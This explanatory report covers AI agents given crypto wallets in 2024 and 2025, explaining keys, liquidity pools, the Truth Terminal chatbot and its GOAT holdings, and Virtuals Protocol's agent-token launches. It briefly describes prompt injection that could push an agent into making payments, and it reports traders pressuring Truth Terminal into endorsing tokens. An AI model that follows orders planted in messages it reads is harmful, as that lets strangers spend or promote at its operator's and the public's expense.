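# AI agents that held crypto wallets and launched tokens, 2024 to 2025

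## How a program can hold money on a blockchain

In 2024 and 2025, software developers gave cryptocurrency wallets to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses what to do next and ordinary software tools carry it out. Many of these agents also had a social media account and their own token that the public could trade, and some soon had holdings worth millions of dollars at the latest price. The cases differ considerably in how the money arrived and who really controlled it, but they all relied on the fact that a blockchain will move funds for any person or program that can produce the right signature.

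A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and payments of which many computers keep identical copies. A payment is recorded when enough of these computers, called nodes, accept it, and no bank can refuse or cancel it. Bitcoin is the oldest such network, but agents have mostly used Ethereum, whose currency is ether; Solana, whose currency is SOL; and Base, a cheaper network that the American exchange company Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

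### Keys, addresses and signatures

Receiving money on Ethereum requires an address, which software can generate from just a random number, for free and without anyone's permission. *Ethereum accounts*, a page in the Ethereum project's documentation, describes the steps. The software picks a private key, which is a secret number of 64 hexadecimal digits, and uses elliptic-curve arithmetic to compute a public key from it. A hash function called Keccak-256 then converts the public key into a shorter, fixed-length string, and the last 20 bytes of that string are the address. Anyone who has the private key can quickly recompute the address, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the address.

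To spend money, the sender uses the private key to sign a transaction ("5 ether from this address to that one"). The signature is a string of digits that is valid only for that key and that transaction. The nodes recover the public key from the signature and check that it matches the sending address. They also check that the balance covers the payment and that the transaction carries the next number in the account's running count, so that nobody can submit an old payment a second time. The private key is never sent over the network, according to *Cryptography*, a textbook chapter published by O'Reilly.

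These checks do not identify who or what made the signature. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that observers may therefore struggle to tell an agent's activity from a person's. However, every transaction is public, and investigators can sometimes link an address to a person when its funds pass through an exchange that identifies its customers.

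The coins stay on the ledger, and anyone with a copy of the private key can spend them. A wallet is the software or service that stores private keys and signs transactions with them. Some wallets are custodial, meaning a company keeps the keys and can refuse to sign. Under self-custody, no outside company can sign for the funds or withhold them.

A bank account, by contrast, requires an identified customer. Under the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, part of the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before opening an account. It must also verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, for instance from a passport. A company can be a customer if it has papers such as articles of incorporation, but a program has no such papers. Having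 a human open the account for the program does not solve the problem. When someone opens an account on another person's behalf, the bank must identify the person represented, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance from the FFIEC, the council of US bank supervisors.

Software can still spend money held in a bank. Marino and Juels list several products that let agents make purchases through card networks and bank accounts. But the account belongs to an identified customer, and the bank can freeze it or often reverse a mistaken payment. On a blockchain, identity checks apply mainly when people exchange crypto for ordinary money.

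### Fees, contracts and tokens

Every transaction costs a network fee, which the sender usually pays in the network's own currency. An Ethereum address that holds a million dollars' worth of a token but no ether can't move the token until someone sends it ether or pays the fee on its behalf. Fees also help explain which networks agent projects chose. In the survey *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 27.6% of token deployments on Base and 21.1% on Solana, both low-fee networks, compared with 16.8% on Ethereum. The survey's revised version uses market data from 1 September 2026.

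A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It has an address and can hold money, but it has no private key. Its code alone determines what it pays out and when. On Ethereum nobody can edit that code after publication, although developers can build in a way to change what the contract does, such as having it pass each call to a second, replaceable contract. A contract runs only when a transaction reaches it. The agents of 2024 and 2025 were therefore not smart contracts. Their language models ran on ordinary computers, and the agents sent signed transactions to the blockchain, as a person with a phone does.

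Most tokens on Ethereum are entries in a smart contract's table of balances. A developer creates a token by publishing a short contract that assigns, say, a billion units to the developer's own address. This costs little more than the network fee. Websites called launchpads let people create a token by filling in a form, and some sell the new token along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy.

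A memecoin is a token that carries no claim on any income and whose price depends on attention. In February 2025, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* that such coins resemble collectibles because speculation drives their value and they convey no right to a business's profits or assets. The staff concluded that memecoins of this type are not securities and that federal securities law does not protect their buyers. The statement had no legal force. In March 2026, the SEC and the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, issued a joint interpretation, *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*. It covers memecoins under digital collectibles, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification*.

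Stablecoins are tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar, because a company promises to redeem them at that price. The company can usually freeze them too. Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, can block any address on every blockchain where its coins circulate. The owner of a blocked address still has the key and can produce valid signatures, but Circle's contract rejects the transfer, so none of the address's USDC can move. Circle's published policy limits blocking to legal orders and threats to the network's security. According to the *GENIUS Act Summary* (2025), that year's US stablecoin law requires issuers to maintain the technical means to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy coins.

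CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026), a trade press article, contrasts 16 business wallets that Circle froze in a sealed civil case with 15 thefts since 2022, worth $420 million, in which critics alleged that it acted too slowly. Circle can freeze an agent's USDC, but ether and SOL have no issuer that can do the same. A list of the agent's holdings in dollars doesn't show this difference.

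### The agent loop

An operator is the person or company that runs an agent and can change or stop it. Suppose an operator has told an agent to answer messages on a social network and tip people for good replies. The surrounding program sends the language model the operator's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, the latest messages and a record of earlier steps. The model returns text that may include a request, in a fixed format, to use the payment tool to send a certain amount to a certain address. If it does, the program builds the transaction, passes it to the wallet for a signature and broadcasts it. The program then adds the confirmation or error to the record, which the model uses to generate its next response.

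In a careful design, the private key never appears in the text that the model reads, so a stranger who chats with the agent cannot get it to reveal the key. The stranger may still get it to make a payment through prompt injection. The model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's message together as text, so an attacker can include a sentence that the agent treats as an order. Agents can also make payments by mistake. Marino and Juels list invented facts, faulty tool use and software bugs among the causes of agents' errors, and stress that no institution is in place to reverse the resulting payments. They acknowledge exceptions, such as Ethereum having rolled back its ledger at least once.

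### What it means for an agent to "have" money

Press reports of agents with fortunes tend to run four things together.

A program can be said to hold money if it owns a blockchain address, but in practice this often means only that someone has announced the address as the agent's. The ledger doesn't record owners' names. Anyone can send tokens to a published address without asking, so tokens held there aren't evidence that the agent did anything to get them. Whether a program can legally own property is a separate question.

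To sign a transaction, the agent's software needs access to either the private key or a service that signs on request. A developer who generated the key can keep a copy and sign with it too, and the developer's signatures would look the same as the agent's on the ledger.

What gets signed depends on the controls between the model's output and the wallet. A human may approve each payment, or the software may enforce a daily limit. Marino and Juels recommend that researchers explore spending limits and wallets that need a human's signature alongside the agent's. Shen and colleagues describe newer Ethereum standards that let an account give an agent limited authority, which the owner can withdraw, instead of the key itself. A person who asks a chatbot which token to buy and then approves the purchase lets the model decide but still signs the transaction. A simple trading script signs transactions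 without a language model, buying whenever a price falls below a set level.

Freedom from an operator is the rarest of the four. Somebody pays for the server and the model, writes the standing instructions and can change them. An agent may choose all its trades and still have an operator who could switch it off and move the funds. Some developers tried to give up that power by generating the key inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents.

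### Paper value and sale value

Reported values of an agent's tokens should be read with care because reporters usually base them on the latest trade. For a new token, that trade has often taken place in a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two assets and swaps one for the other. The most common design follows the constant-product rule, which Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a set of contracts on Ethereum, writes as x × y = k. In a pool of tokens and dollars (in practice, often a stablecoin, ether or SOL instead of dollars), the number of tokens times the number of dollars must stay the same after every trade, aside from fees. The quoted price is the number of dollars divided by the number of tokens.

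Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 tokens and $1,000,000, so the price is $1 and the product of the two amounts is 1,000,000,000,000. Someone outside the pool holds another 1,000,000 tokens, worth $1,000,000 on paper, and sells them all to the pool. The pool now has 2,000,000 tokens and must have $500,000 to keep the product fixed, so the seller receives the other $500,000. The price falls to $500,000 divided by 2,000,000, or 25 cents. Selling in two halves with no other trades in between would bring in the same total, $333,333 for the first half and $166,667 for the second.

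The general formula, from Raydium's *Constant-product AMM*, the documentation of an exchange on Solana, is that a seller of h tokens receives y × h / (x + h), where x and y are the tokens and dollars in the pool before the sale. Dividing by the paper value, h × y / x, leaves x / (x + h). The seller's share of the paper value depends only on how large the holding is next to the pool's own stock of tokens. For the same pool, again without fees:

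| Tokens sold | Paper value | Dollars received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $9,901 | $0.98 |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $90,909 | $0.83 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $0.25 |
| 10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $909,091 | $0.008 |

The sale cannot bring in more than the dollars in the pool, however many tokens the holder has. Uniswap's usual fee of 0.30% would take only about $750 from the half-million-dollar sale, so nearly all of the shortfall arises because the sale itself pushes the price down.

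The same arithmetic can turn a small purchase into a large gain on paper. Suppose a developer issues a billion tokens and puts 10,000,000 of them into a pool with $10,000. The price is a tenth of a cent, and the market capitalisation (the latest price times the number of tokens in circulation, here all billion) is $1 million. One buyer then spends $10,000. The pool now has $20,000 and 5,000,000 tokens, the price is 0.4 cents, and the market capitalisation is $4 million. If the developer had given an agent a tenth of the supply, the agent's tokens would have risen in value by $300,000 on paper. But the agent would get less than $20,000 by selling them all to the pool, because the pool has only $20,000.

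Holders sometimes do better than the formula predicts, because they can sell in several pools and on ordinary exchanges, or sell slowly while new buyers arrive. They can also do worse, because the ledger is public and other traders may rush to sell when a famous address starts selling. The market capitalisation of a whole group of tokens is also paper value, and it can shrink without anyone stealing or spending anything. Shen and colleagues put the combined market capitalisation of 979 tokens connected with AI agents at $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026, with a median of $234,397. In April 2025, 275 such tokens had a combined capitalisation of $18.05 billion, and the 195 of them that still traded seventeen months later came to $11.48 billion.

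An address and a balance don't show the two things that matter about any agent's reported fortune: how the agent got the money, and who could spend it or take it away.

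## Truth Terminal: a chatbot enriched by gifts and a memecoin

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with an account on the social network X. In July 2024 a venture capitalist gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Strangers later sent it hundreds of different tokens, which had a paper value of about $43 million by January 2025. Some observers called it the first AI millionaire. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, managed the wallet when most of the tokens arrived.

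### From recorded conversations to an X account

In March 2024 Ayrey opened a website called Infinite Backrooms, according to Blockworks' timeline *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. The site published automated conversations between two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a language model made by Anthropic. Ayrey told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that he steered one copy towards subjects such as consciousness and self-awareness and prompted the other to simulate a computer, which made it act less like a helpful assistant. The site collected about 9,000 conversations, and in one of them the two copies made up a religion about "goatse", an obscene photograph from early internet shock sites. In April Ayrey published a mock-scholarly paper on this religion with Claude as co-author.

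Ayrey then made his own model. He fine-tuned a version of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable language model, by training it further on a much smaller body of text. *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew's interview with him, gives the size of this text as about 500 megabytes. Ayrey had wanted a copy of himself that could talk to Claude endlessly, but he told Pirate Wires that a coding mistake had filled the training data with moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse. The resulting model wrote like a crude, attention-seeking teenager and kept returning to goatse.

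The model's X account first posted on 17 June 2024, according to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, though Pirate Wires dates the account to July. It had only a few dozen followers at first, according to The Information, a technology news site.

### The grant

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was an early follower. On 8 July he posted "FREE @truth_terminal". International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports the public exchange that followed. The account posted that it refused to be bought. Andreessen suggested a grant instead of an investment and asked what the bot needed. It listed its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings", and $20,000 to $30,000 as a reserve in case something impaired its ability to make money. Andreessen called the terms acceptable, asked for a bitcoin address and sent $50,000.

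Andreessen later said he had made a personal, unconditional research grant to the bot and to Ayrey, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. He therefore got no share in anything. The grant is the easiest part of the bot's fortune to value because anyone can sell $50,000 worth of bitcoin without moving the price, which is not true of most of the assets the bot received later.

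During the exchange, the account had also posted a plan to launch a token that only people with a record of engaging with it could buy. The Daily Dot quoted a later conversation on Infinite Backrooms that listed the bot's goals, including launching a token to raise $5 million, writing fart jokes and planting forests. Squiffs reported in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that X users began replying to the account in the hope of qualifying. The token that made the bot famous originated separately from these plans.

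### An anonymous user creates GOAT

By the autumn the account was posting about "Goatseus Maximus", a supposed new species of goatse. On 10 October 2024 an anonymous user created a memecoin with that name, abbreviated to GOAT, on pump.fun, a launchpad on the Solana blockchain. According to Ayrey, the creator then tagged the bot. Early buyers kept replying to the account to get it to discuss the token, and it eventually posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana." Squiffs reported that GOAT's market capitalisation rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million.

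The claim that an AI had launched its own cryptocurrency spread the following Tuesday. A popular X account wrote that Andreessen had sent $50,000 to an AI agent to help it escape, and that the agent had now "spawned" a crypto worth $150 million. Many readers wrongly took this to mean that the bot had created GOAT. DL News found that the token had doubled in value by the end of that day, so the mistake probably helped push up its price.

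The mistaken belief that the bot created the token persisted. Andreessen Horowitz's notes to its podcast episode about the affair, *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), credit an anonymous developer with the token, but the transcript site Glasp's summary of the episode says that an AI bot created it. The heading of a translated version, ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), refers to an AI that turned $50,000 into millions, as though the grant had grown through investment, when in fact other people gave the bot its GOAT.

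GOAT's market capitalisation reached $300 million within a week of the launch and passed $800 million within two. Pirate Wires reports a peak of $1.3 billion.

### Who wrote the posts and who held the keys

Ayrey has consistently said that the model wrote its own posts. In a statement translated in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he added that he did not insert information into its prompts. He has been less consistent about his own role in what appeared on X. In July 2024 he said that he filtered the model's replies for bigotry and dangerous ideas before posting them, and Blockworks wrote in October that he approved the posts. But around the same time he told people that he monitored the account and had deleted only two posts, both showing the goatse picture. Since those two posts had already gone out, either his checks were loose or he had relaxed them since July.

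Ayrey described a more active role to Agnew. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and Ayrey said that he selected among these branches and worked towards the novel ones. The model could still have written every word, but the person who selects has a good deal of influence. If one draft in ten asks for money, someone who reads ten drafts will find at least one such request about 65% of the time, and can publish it without having written anything.

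It is hard to tell how much Ayrey's choice among the model's possible continuations mattered for GOAT. The Information reports that the bot promoted the token without prompting from Ayrey. Shortly after the endorsement, Ayrey complained that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and said he would have to rethink how the system handled mentions. If every available continuation promoted a coin, his choice made little difference to the subject. Traders probably caused this, since their messages were part of the text the model was continuing. Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged the bot towards Andreessen in July, but offered no evidence. By The Information's account, Andreessen followed the bot and started chatting to it.

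There is much less doubt about who controlled the money. Ayrey confirmed in July that he had created the bitcoin wallet, and DL News concluded that he appeared to have also created the wallet that received GOAT. In late October, Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* reported that the bot could not yet sign transactions. Traders coaxed an address out of it, but it could not spend what they sent there, so at this stage it fell short of the full agent loop.

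In the ChainCatcher statement, Ayrey said that he managed the wallet himself and would transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. He would leave the bot's tokens alone until that entity had a transparent way of making decisions. He also disclosed that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, all of it received from other people, and had given some away to friends and AI researchers. He said he had not traded since the excitement began, because he knew too much about how the bot worked for his trading to be fair.

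Nothing in the wallet's design enforced these promises. Anyone who obtained Ayrey's keys could have emptied the wallet, whatever Ayrey intended. He was hacked at some point, and he told Pirate Wires that the hacker, a man in Australia, had cheated token buyers and wasted the money in online casinos.

### What the wallet held

Traders gave Truth Terminal nearly 2 million GOAT tokens, whose value on paper grew as the token's price rose. Blockworks counted these and Ayrey's own tokens together as about 0.3% of the supply, which implies a supply of roughly a billion. When GOAT's market capitalisation was $150 million, the bot's share was worth about $300,000, the figure Know Your Meme gives. The same holding was worth about $1.6 million at a market capitalisation of $800 million and, with no further gifts or trades, would have been worth about $2.6 million at the $1.3 billion peak.

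People sent other tokens too, more than 300 kinds by late October. Blockworks compared the wallet to a billboard, because anyone who looked it up would see the names of all the tokens in it. The gifts cost the senders very little, because many of the tokens were new and almost worthless until other people started buying them.

The largest gift in October was half the supply of a memecoin called SCOOP. Readers of the Infinite Backrooms logs found a passage in which one of the Claude copies outlined the coin and asked for half of the supply. Somebody created SCOOP and sent that half to Truth Terminal's wallet. The gift was valued at more than $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Since the wallet held half of all SCOOP, a trading pool could hold at most the other half, and traders owned some of that. The constant-product formula therefore implies that selling the whole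 gift would have brought in less than half of its quoted value.

Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token, worth $43 million on paper. She warned that the bot could not readily sell most of them without wrecking the projects that had sent them. The total is also uncertain. More than $25 million of it came from 90,000 units of a token called BORI, or roughly $280 each, and that figure may contain an error. The same article gives the bot's remaining stock of another token as 5.1 billion units, but its own prices imply 5.1 million.

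That other token was Fartcoin, a memecoin inspired by the bot's posts, whose market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion in January. Its supporters had sent large amounts to the wallet, and it is the only holding that Ayrey is reported to have sold on any scale. He arranged a private sale of 15 million Fartcoin, in which the two sides agree on a price directly and the tokens do not pass through a liquidity pool and lower its price. Ayrey required the buyer to hold the tokens "responsibly", according to Jakobson in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. At the market price of $1.45 on 23 January, the tokens would have been worth about $21.8 million. The reports do not give the price paid, but a buyer taking on that many tokens and promising not to sell quickly would normally expect a discount. The 5.1 million Fartcoin left in the wallet had a paper value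 of $7.4 million.

The latest figure is far lower, at $17,485 under Truth Terminal's management. It comes from *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of crypto projects that offer AI-driven trading or investment advice.

| Date | Reported holdings | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $50,000 in bitcoin | DL News |
| Late October 2024 | Nearly 2 million GOAT, SCOOP priced at $4.4 million to $7 million, and some 300 other tokens | Blockworks |
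| January 2025 | More than 500 kinds of token, $43 million in total | Vasileva |
| 30 November 2025 | $17,485 | Yu and colleagues |

Falling prices can explain only part of the drop between the last two rows. Yu and colleagues found that the combined market capitalisation of AI-agent tokens fell by 88% to 99% between January and the middle of 2025. That would have reduced the $43 million to between $430,000 and $5.2 million. If the wallet still had its 5.1 million Fartcoin in November, Fartcoin would have had to fall from $1.45 to about a third of a cent for the total to be $17,485, even if every other token was worth nothing.

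So either people had sold or moved most of the tokens by then, or the study's figure leaves out some of the wallets. The second explanation is quite plausible. According to the study, Truth Terminal describes its trades in dashboards or social media posts without giving blockchain addresses that outsiders could check, and Ayrey had already moved tokens to new addresses in January. The $17,485 is therefore best treated as a minimum. The memecoin market that produced the gifts has since shrunk, from $137.9 billion in early 2025 to $23.7 billion in 2026, according to *Der Memecoin-Markt hat über 70 Prozent seines Werts verloren*, an article from the German crypto news site BTC-ECHO.

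### The foundation

In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation and a treasury for the bot, providing the legal entity he had promised. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reported that a review had found him legally responsible for the bot's wallet, intellectual property and general management. Tax was one reason to change this. Vasileva wrote that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. If a tax authority had treated the gifts as his income, he could have owed tax on tokens that he could not sell for anything near their quoted price.

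The foundation can hire staff and buy computer hardware, and it can enter into contracts on the bot's behalf through human custodians. Ayrey said his goal for 2025 was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity", but the foundation changed only which people were responsible. Pirate Wires reported in 2025 that the model had repeatedly offered Ayrey all of its memecoin money in conversations hosted by his research lab. Those offers had no effect on the tokens unless a person with the keys acted on them.

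### A new kind of funding or a promotion

In *Truth Terminal*, the notes to their podcast episode, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) call the bot autonomous and present its story as a sign of what community-driven systems could do. Crypto users on X had already praised the July grant as "permissionless funding". They had a point about speed and access, since a hobbyist in New Zealand received $50,000 after a short public exchange on X, for a project with no product or legal entity. For the later gifts, donors needed only a published wallet address.

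Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that all of this was theatre. It says Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey, who could change the bot's code or shut it down at any moment, and that both men played up the comedy of a machine bargaining for its freedom. The evidence supports Protos on the question of control, since Andreessen's own statement names Ayrey as a recipient and the bot could not have spent the bitcoin without him.

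The evidence that Ayrey was running a promotion for profit is weaker. He denied any part in launching GOAT, and no one has shown otherwise. He had a reason to want a high price, since his 1.25 million GOAT would have been worth about $1.6 million at the peak, but he disclosed the holding and said he was not trading. The Fartcoin sold in January belonged to the bot, and the stated purpose of the sale was to pay for the bot's operation and development.

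Both readings leave open how far the model's writing persuaded people to give money. The grant is the clearest example, because the account published an itemised request and Andreessen, a stranger, paid it within days. Ayrey also told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to take actions on its behalf through its humour and stickiness. But Andreessen is very rich and was enjoying a joke in public, and Ayrey had been choosing which of the model's jokes to pursue. A request for $50,000 from an account with a few thousand followers would normally fail, and nobody has counted the bots that asked for money and received none.

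The tokens are weaker evidence, even though they make up nearly all of the paper value. People who sent them mostly wanted publicity for their own coins and gave up little to get it. The bot's GOAT holding got its value from buyers, who bought partly because of the posts, partly because of Andreessen's name and partly because of a false story about who had made the coin. Many were betting that the story would appeal to other people as much as it did to them.

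The bot was also easy to persuade. Early buyers of GOAT got it to endorse the token by asking repeatedly, and the account once posted about a token after someone threatened to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce how much the bot interacted with crypto traders. Until then, strangers could change what Truth Terminal advertised by messaging it, but they could not make it pay anyone, because Ayrey held the keys.

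## Virtuals Protocol: selling tokens in thousands of agents

A stranger created GOAT, and the token's only link to Truth Terminal was attention. In the same month, October 2024, the platform Virtuals Protocol began letting anyone set up an AI agent together with a token, which the platform would issue and open a market for. More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, according to Yu and colleagues.

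According to Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is in pursuit of a true Agent-to-Agent Economy*, Jansen Teng and classmates from Imperial College London founded the business behind the platform as a venture studio for games and technology. Virtuals presented agents as small businesses that the public could own together. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, repeated this description in an early profile but added that the agents' income and treasury functions were not yet running. Most users had come to the platform to speculate on new tokens.

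### The launch curve

A creator first paid a fee in VIRTUAL, the platform's own token. *Virtuals*, an undated guide to launching on the platform, gives the fee as 100 VIRTUAL, or about $150 at the time. The fee in October 2024 may have been different. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026) found that creating an agent is now free, though one route for adding a token still costs 100 VIRTUAL.

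The platform then issued one billion units of the agent's token and put them on a bonding curve, where people could buy them with VIRTUAL. The creator could buy first. Once buyers had paid in about 42,000 VIRTUAL, the agent "graduated", and the platform moved trading to an open liquidity pool on Uniswap.

The curve follows the constant-product rule, which needs money in the pool to set a price. A new agent has none, so the contract counts a starting reserve of R VIRTUAL that no buyer has paid in. After buyers add d VIRTUAL, net of fees, the contract holds R / (R + d) of the tokens and the buyers hold d / (R + d). The market capitalisation of the whole supply is then (R + d)² / R.

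The guide's examples fit a reserve of 6,000 VIRTUAL, though it doesn't state R. With a 1% fee, a creator who pays 2,000 VIRTUAL adds 1,980 to the curve. That buys 24.8% of the supply (1,980 / 7,980) and brings the market capitalisation to about 10,600 VIRTUAL (7,980² / 6,000), both of which match the guide's figures.

The guide's other example shows that the 42,000 does not include the starting reserve. In that example, buyers own 87.4% of the token and its market capitalisation is 377,000 VIRTUAL. The formula gives those figures when buyers pay 42,000 on top of the reserve. If the 42,000 included the reserve, buyers would have added only 36,000 and would own 85.7% of a token with a market capitalisation of 294,000 VIRTUAL.

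| VIRTUAL paid so far, before the 1% fee | Share of tokens sold | Market capitalisation in VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 24.8% | 10,613 |
| 10,000 | 62.3% | 42,135 |
| 20,000 | 76.7% | 110,940 |
| 42,000 | 87.4% | 377,309 |

At graduation, an agent's market capitalisation was nine times the total buyers had paid for its tokens. At the guide's exchange rate, they had paid $63,000, and the market capitalisation was $565,000.

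The curve also rewarded whoever bought first. If the creator spends 2,000 VIRTUAL at the start and other people spend the remaining 40,000, the creator's tokens have a paper value of about 93,600 VIRTUAL just before graduation. Selling them all back to the curve would bring in about 31,200 after the fee, a third of the paper value but more than 15 times what the creator paid. The sale would remove three-quarters of the VIRTUAL in the contract, leaving about 10,000 for the other buyers, who hold 62.6% of the supply.

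Coin Bureau reports that when an agent token graduates, the platform locks its claim on the Uniswap pool for ten years, so the creator can't withdraw the pool's VIRTUAL and disappear. But anyone who holds the agent's tokens can still sell them into the pool, which also takes VIRTUAL out.

People needed VIRTUAL to buy any agent's token, so a rush for those tokens also pushed up the price of VIRTUAL. That raised the dollar price of every agent token, even those nobody was trading. VIRTUAL rose by more than 300% in thirty days to a then-record $3.30, according to AMBCrypto's *AI agents transact with VIRTUAL tokens*. At that price, the 650 million VIRTUAL outside the project's treasury were worth about $2.1 billion on paper. In 2026 Forkast put VIRTUAL's market capitalisation at $427 million.

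### What a launched agent consisted of

Virtuals' smart contracts determined how the token a buyer received was connected to an agent. Code4rena, which pays outside researchers to look for flaws in smart contracts, reviewed 43 of them in April and May 2025. Its *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025) covers code that creates, for each agent, a tradable token, the token's pool, a body in which holders can vote, and an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token that serves as the agent's identity.

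The agent's wallet is tied to that NFT through ERC-6551, an Ethereum standard that lets an NFT have its own smart contract account, controlled by whoever owns the NFT. In the code that Code4rena reviewed, the factory contract sends each new NFT to an address labelled as a vault and records the applicant separately as the agent's founder. Whoever controls the vault can therefore move the account's assets, regardless of what the language model outputs.

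The model's own decisions pass through GAME, Virtuals' software for running agents. Yu and colleagues describe two levels, a planner that picks a specialised worker based on the agent's goal, and the worker, which carries out a series of functions that may include blockchain transactions. An agent meant to build an audience could have one worker for writing posts and another for sending tips. The developer decides which functions to include, so an agent can't make payments unless its developer has included a function for them.

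Most developers seem to have aimed for simple agents. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that most agents on the platform had basic connections to outside services and "not a ton" were at an advanced level of execution. The team also said that the successful trading agents had founders who knew about trading. Virtuals sells agent infrastructure and has little reason to understate what its agents can do, so this is fairly strong evidence that most of the 17,000 agents did not run their own finances.

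In the original plan, token holders would profit from an agent's work through buybacks. Users would pay VIRTUAL into an agent's wallet each time they used the agent, according to CoinMarketCap's *What Is Virtuals Protocol*. The system would then use the earnings to buy and destroy the agent's own tokens. In a pool with 42,000 VIRTUAL, spending 1,000 VIRTUAL on the agent's token raises its price by 4.8%. However, holders receive nothing directly and can realise the gain only by selling, which lowers the price again.

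Virtuals has carried out buybacks. Own Your Mind, an anonymous rating site and so a weak source, mentions a programme that used about 13 million VIRTUAL to buy and destroy the tokens of 25 agents. But Coin Bureau cites data from the statistics site DefiLlama showing no revenue for token holders in the thirty days to 7 October 2026. Coin Bureau also warns that an agent token doesn't automatically give its holder a share in a company, ownership of the software or a claim on revenue.

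Voting rights were also insecure. Code4rena's reviewers reported 32 flaws of high or medium severity, including one in how votes are assigned to people who lock up their stake in an agent's pool. Anyone could lock up the smallest possible amount on behalf of a large holder and, in the same step, assign that holder's votes to themselves. Repeating this with several large holders could produce a majority. The researcher who found the flaw tested it on a copy of the live Base network and took over the votes of one agent's main holder. Code4rena rated the flaw "high", but Virtuals classed it as only informational.

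### Luna, the platform's showpiece

The best-known early agent, Luna, came from Virtuals itself. Luna is an animated character in the style of a pop idol and had more than 500,000 TikTok followers by the time of Four Pillars' profile. It streamed around the clock and answered viewers. According to Backpack, a crypto exchange, Luna's first post on X, "hello kittens", appeared on 15 October 2024, and its LUNA token launched the next day.

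Luna began tipping people on X on 26 October, according to Solana Compass. Four Pillars describes a campaign in which Luna sent LUNA tokens to users who had put a Base wallet address in their X profile. Truth Terminal's admirers had sent it tokens in the hope of publicity, whereas Luna's tips gave strangers a reason to pay attention to Luna. Four Pillars reports that LUNA's price rose sharply after the tipping began and that traders then looked for other agents to buy.

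Luna's purchases were small. ChainCatcher reports that it ran a graffiti contest with a $500 prize from its own wallet. It also paid STIX, another agent on the platform, to make images. AMBCrypto gives one payment as 0.261 VIRTUAL, worth 86 cents at VIRTUAL's $3.30 peak, which is close to Solana Compass's figure of $1 per image. According to Vasileva's *New crypto pizza day*, Luna also ordered a pizza for Jesse Pollak, a developer of Base, by contacting a second agent.

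Luna's earnings are much less certain. Solana Compass lists tips, subscriptions, sponsorship and licence fees, and says that fans were tipping about $1.2 million a month within months of the launch. Four months of tips at that rate would exceed the $4.08 million that thousands of agents offering paid work have reportedly earned in total through Virtuals' services marketplace up to October 2026. The marketplace total excludes tips, so both figures could be true, but the tipping figure needs stronger evidence.

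Four Pillars says that Luna wrote its posts and replies without human intervention, while CoinDesk says that the Virtuals team led the project. Neither account establishes who could edit Luna's instructions, set limits on its payments or sign from its wallet. The company that made and promoted Luna could have done all three. Yu and colleagues could not tell whether software or a person had initiated the transactions of two later Virtuals agents, the trading agent Axelrod and the market commentator aixbt, even though both had public addresses.

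Ribbita, another agent from the platform, chose a CryptoPunk, one of an early series of collectible NFTs. ITC.ua reports that it then had limited human help signing the purchase. Headlines described the agent as buying the NFT independently.

### Who should get the cheap tokens?

A token launch that starts at a low price benefits whoever buys at that price. On Virtuals' 2024 bonding curve, that was the creator or the fastest bot. Virtuals has since revised its launch rules several times, mostly to change who gets the early tokens.

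In April 2025, Virtuals replaced its bonding curve with a presale called Genesis. According to DWF Labs, a crypto trading and investment firm, users earned points by taking part in the platform's projects and pledged them for a share of the 37.5% of tokens on sale. No wallet could get more than 0.5% of the supply. Virtuals cancelled any sale that raised less than 42,425 VIRTUAL (42,000 after a 1% fee) and refunded the buyers. Users earned more points by holding their tokens, while selling early temporarily reduced their power in later sales.

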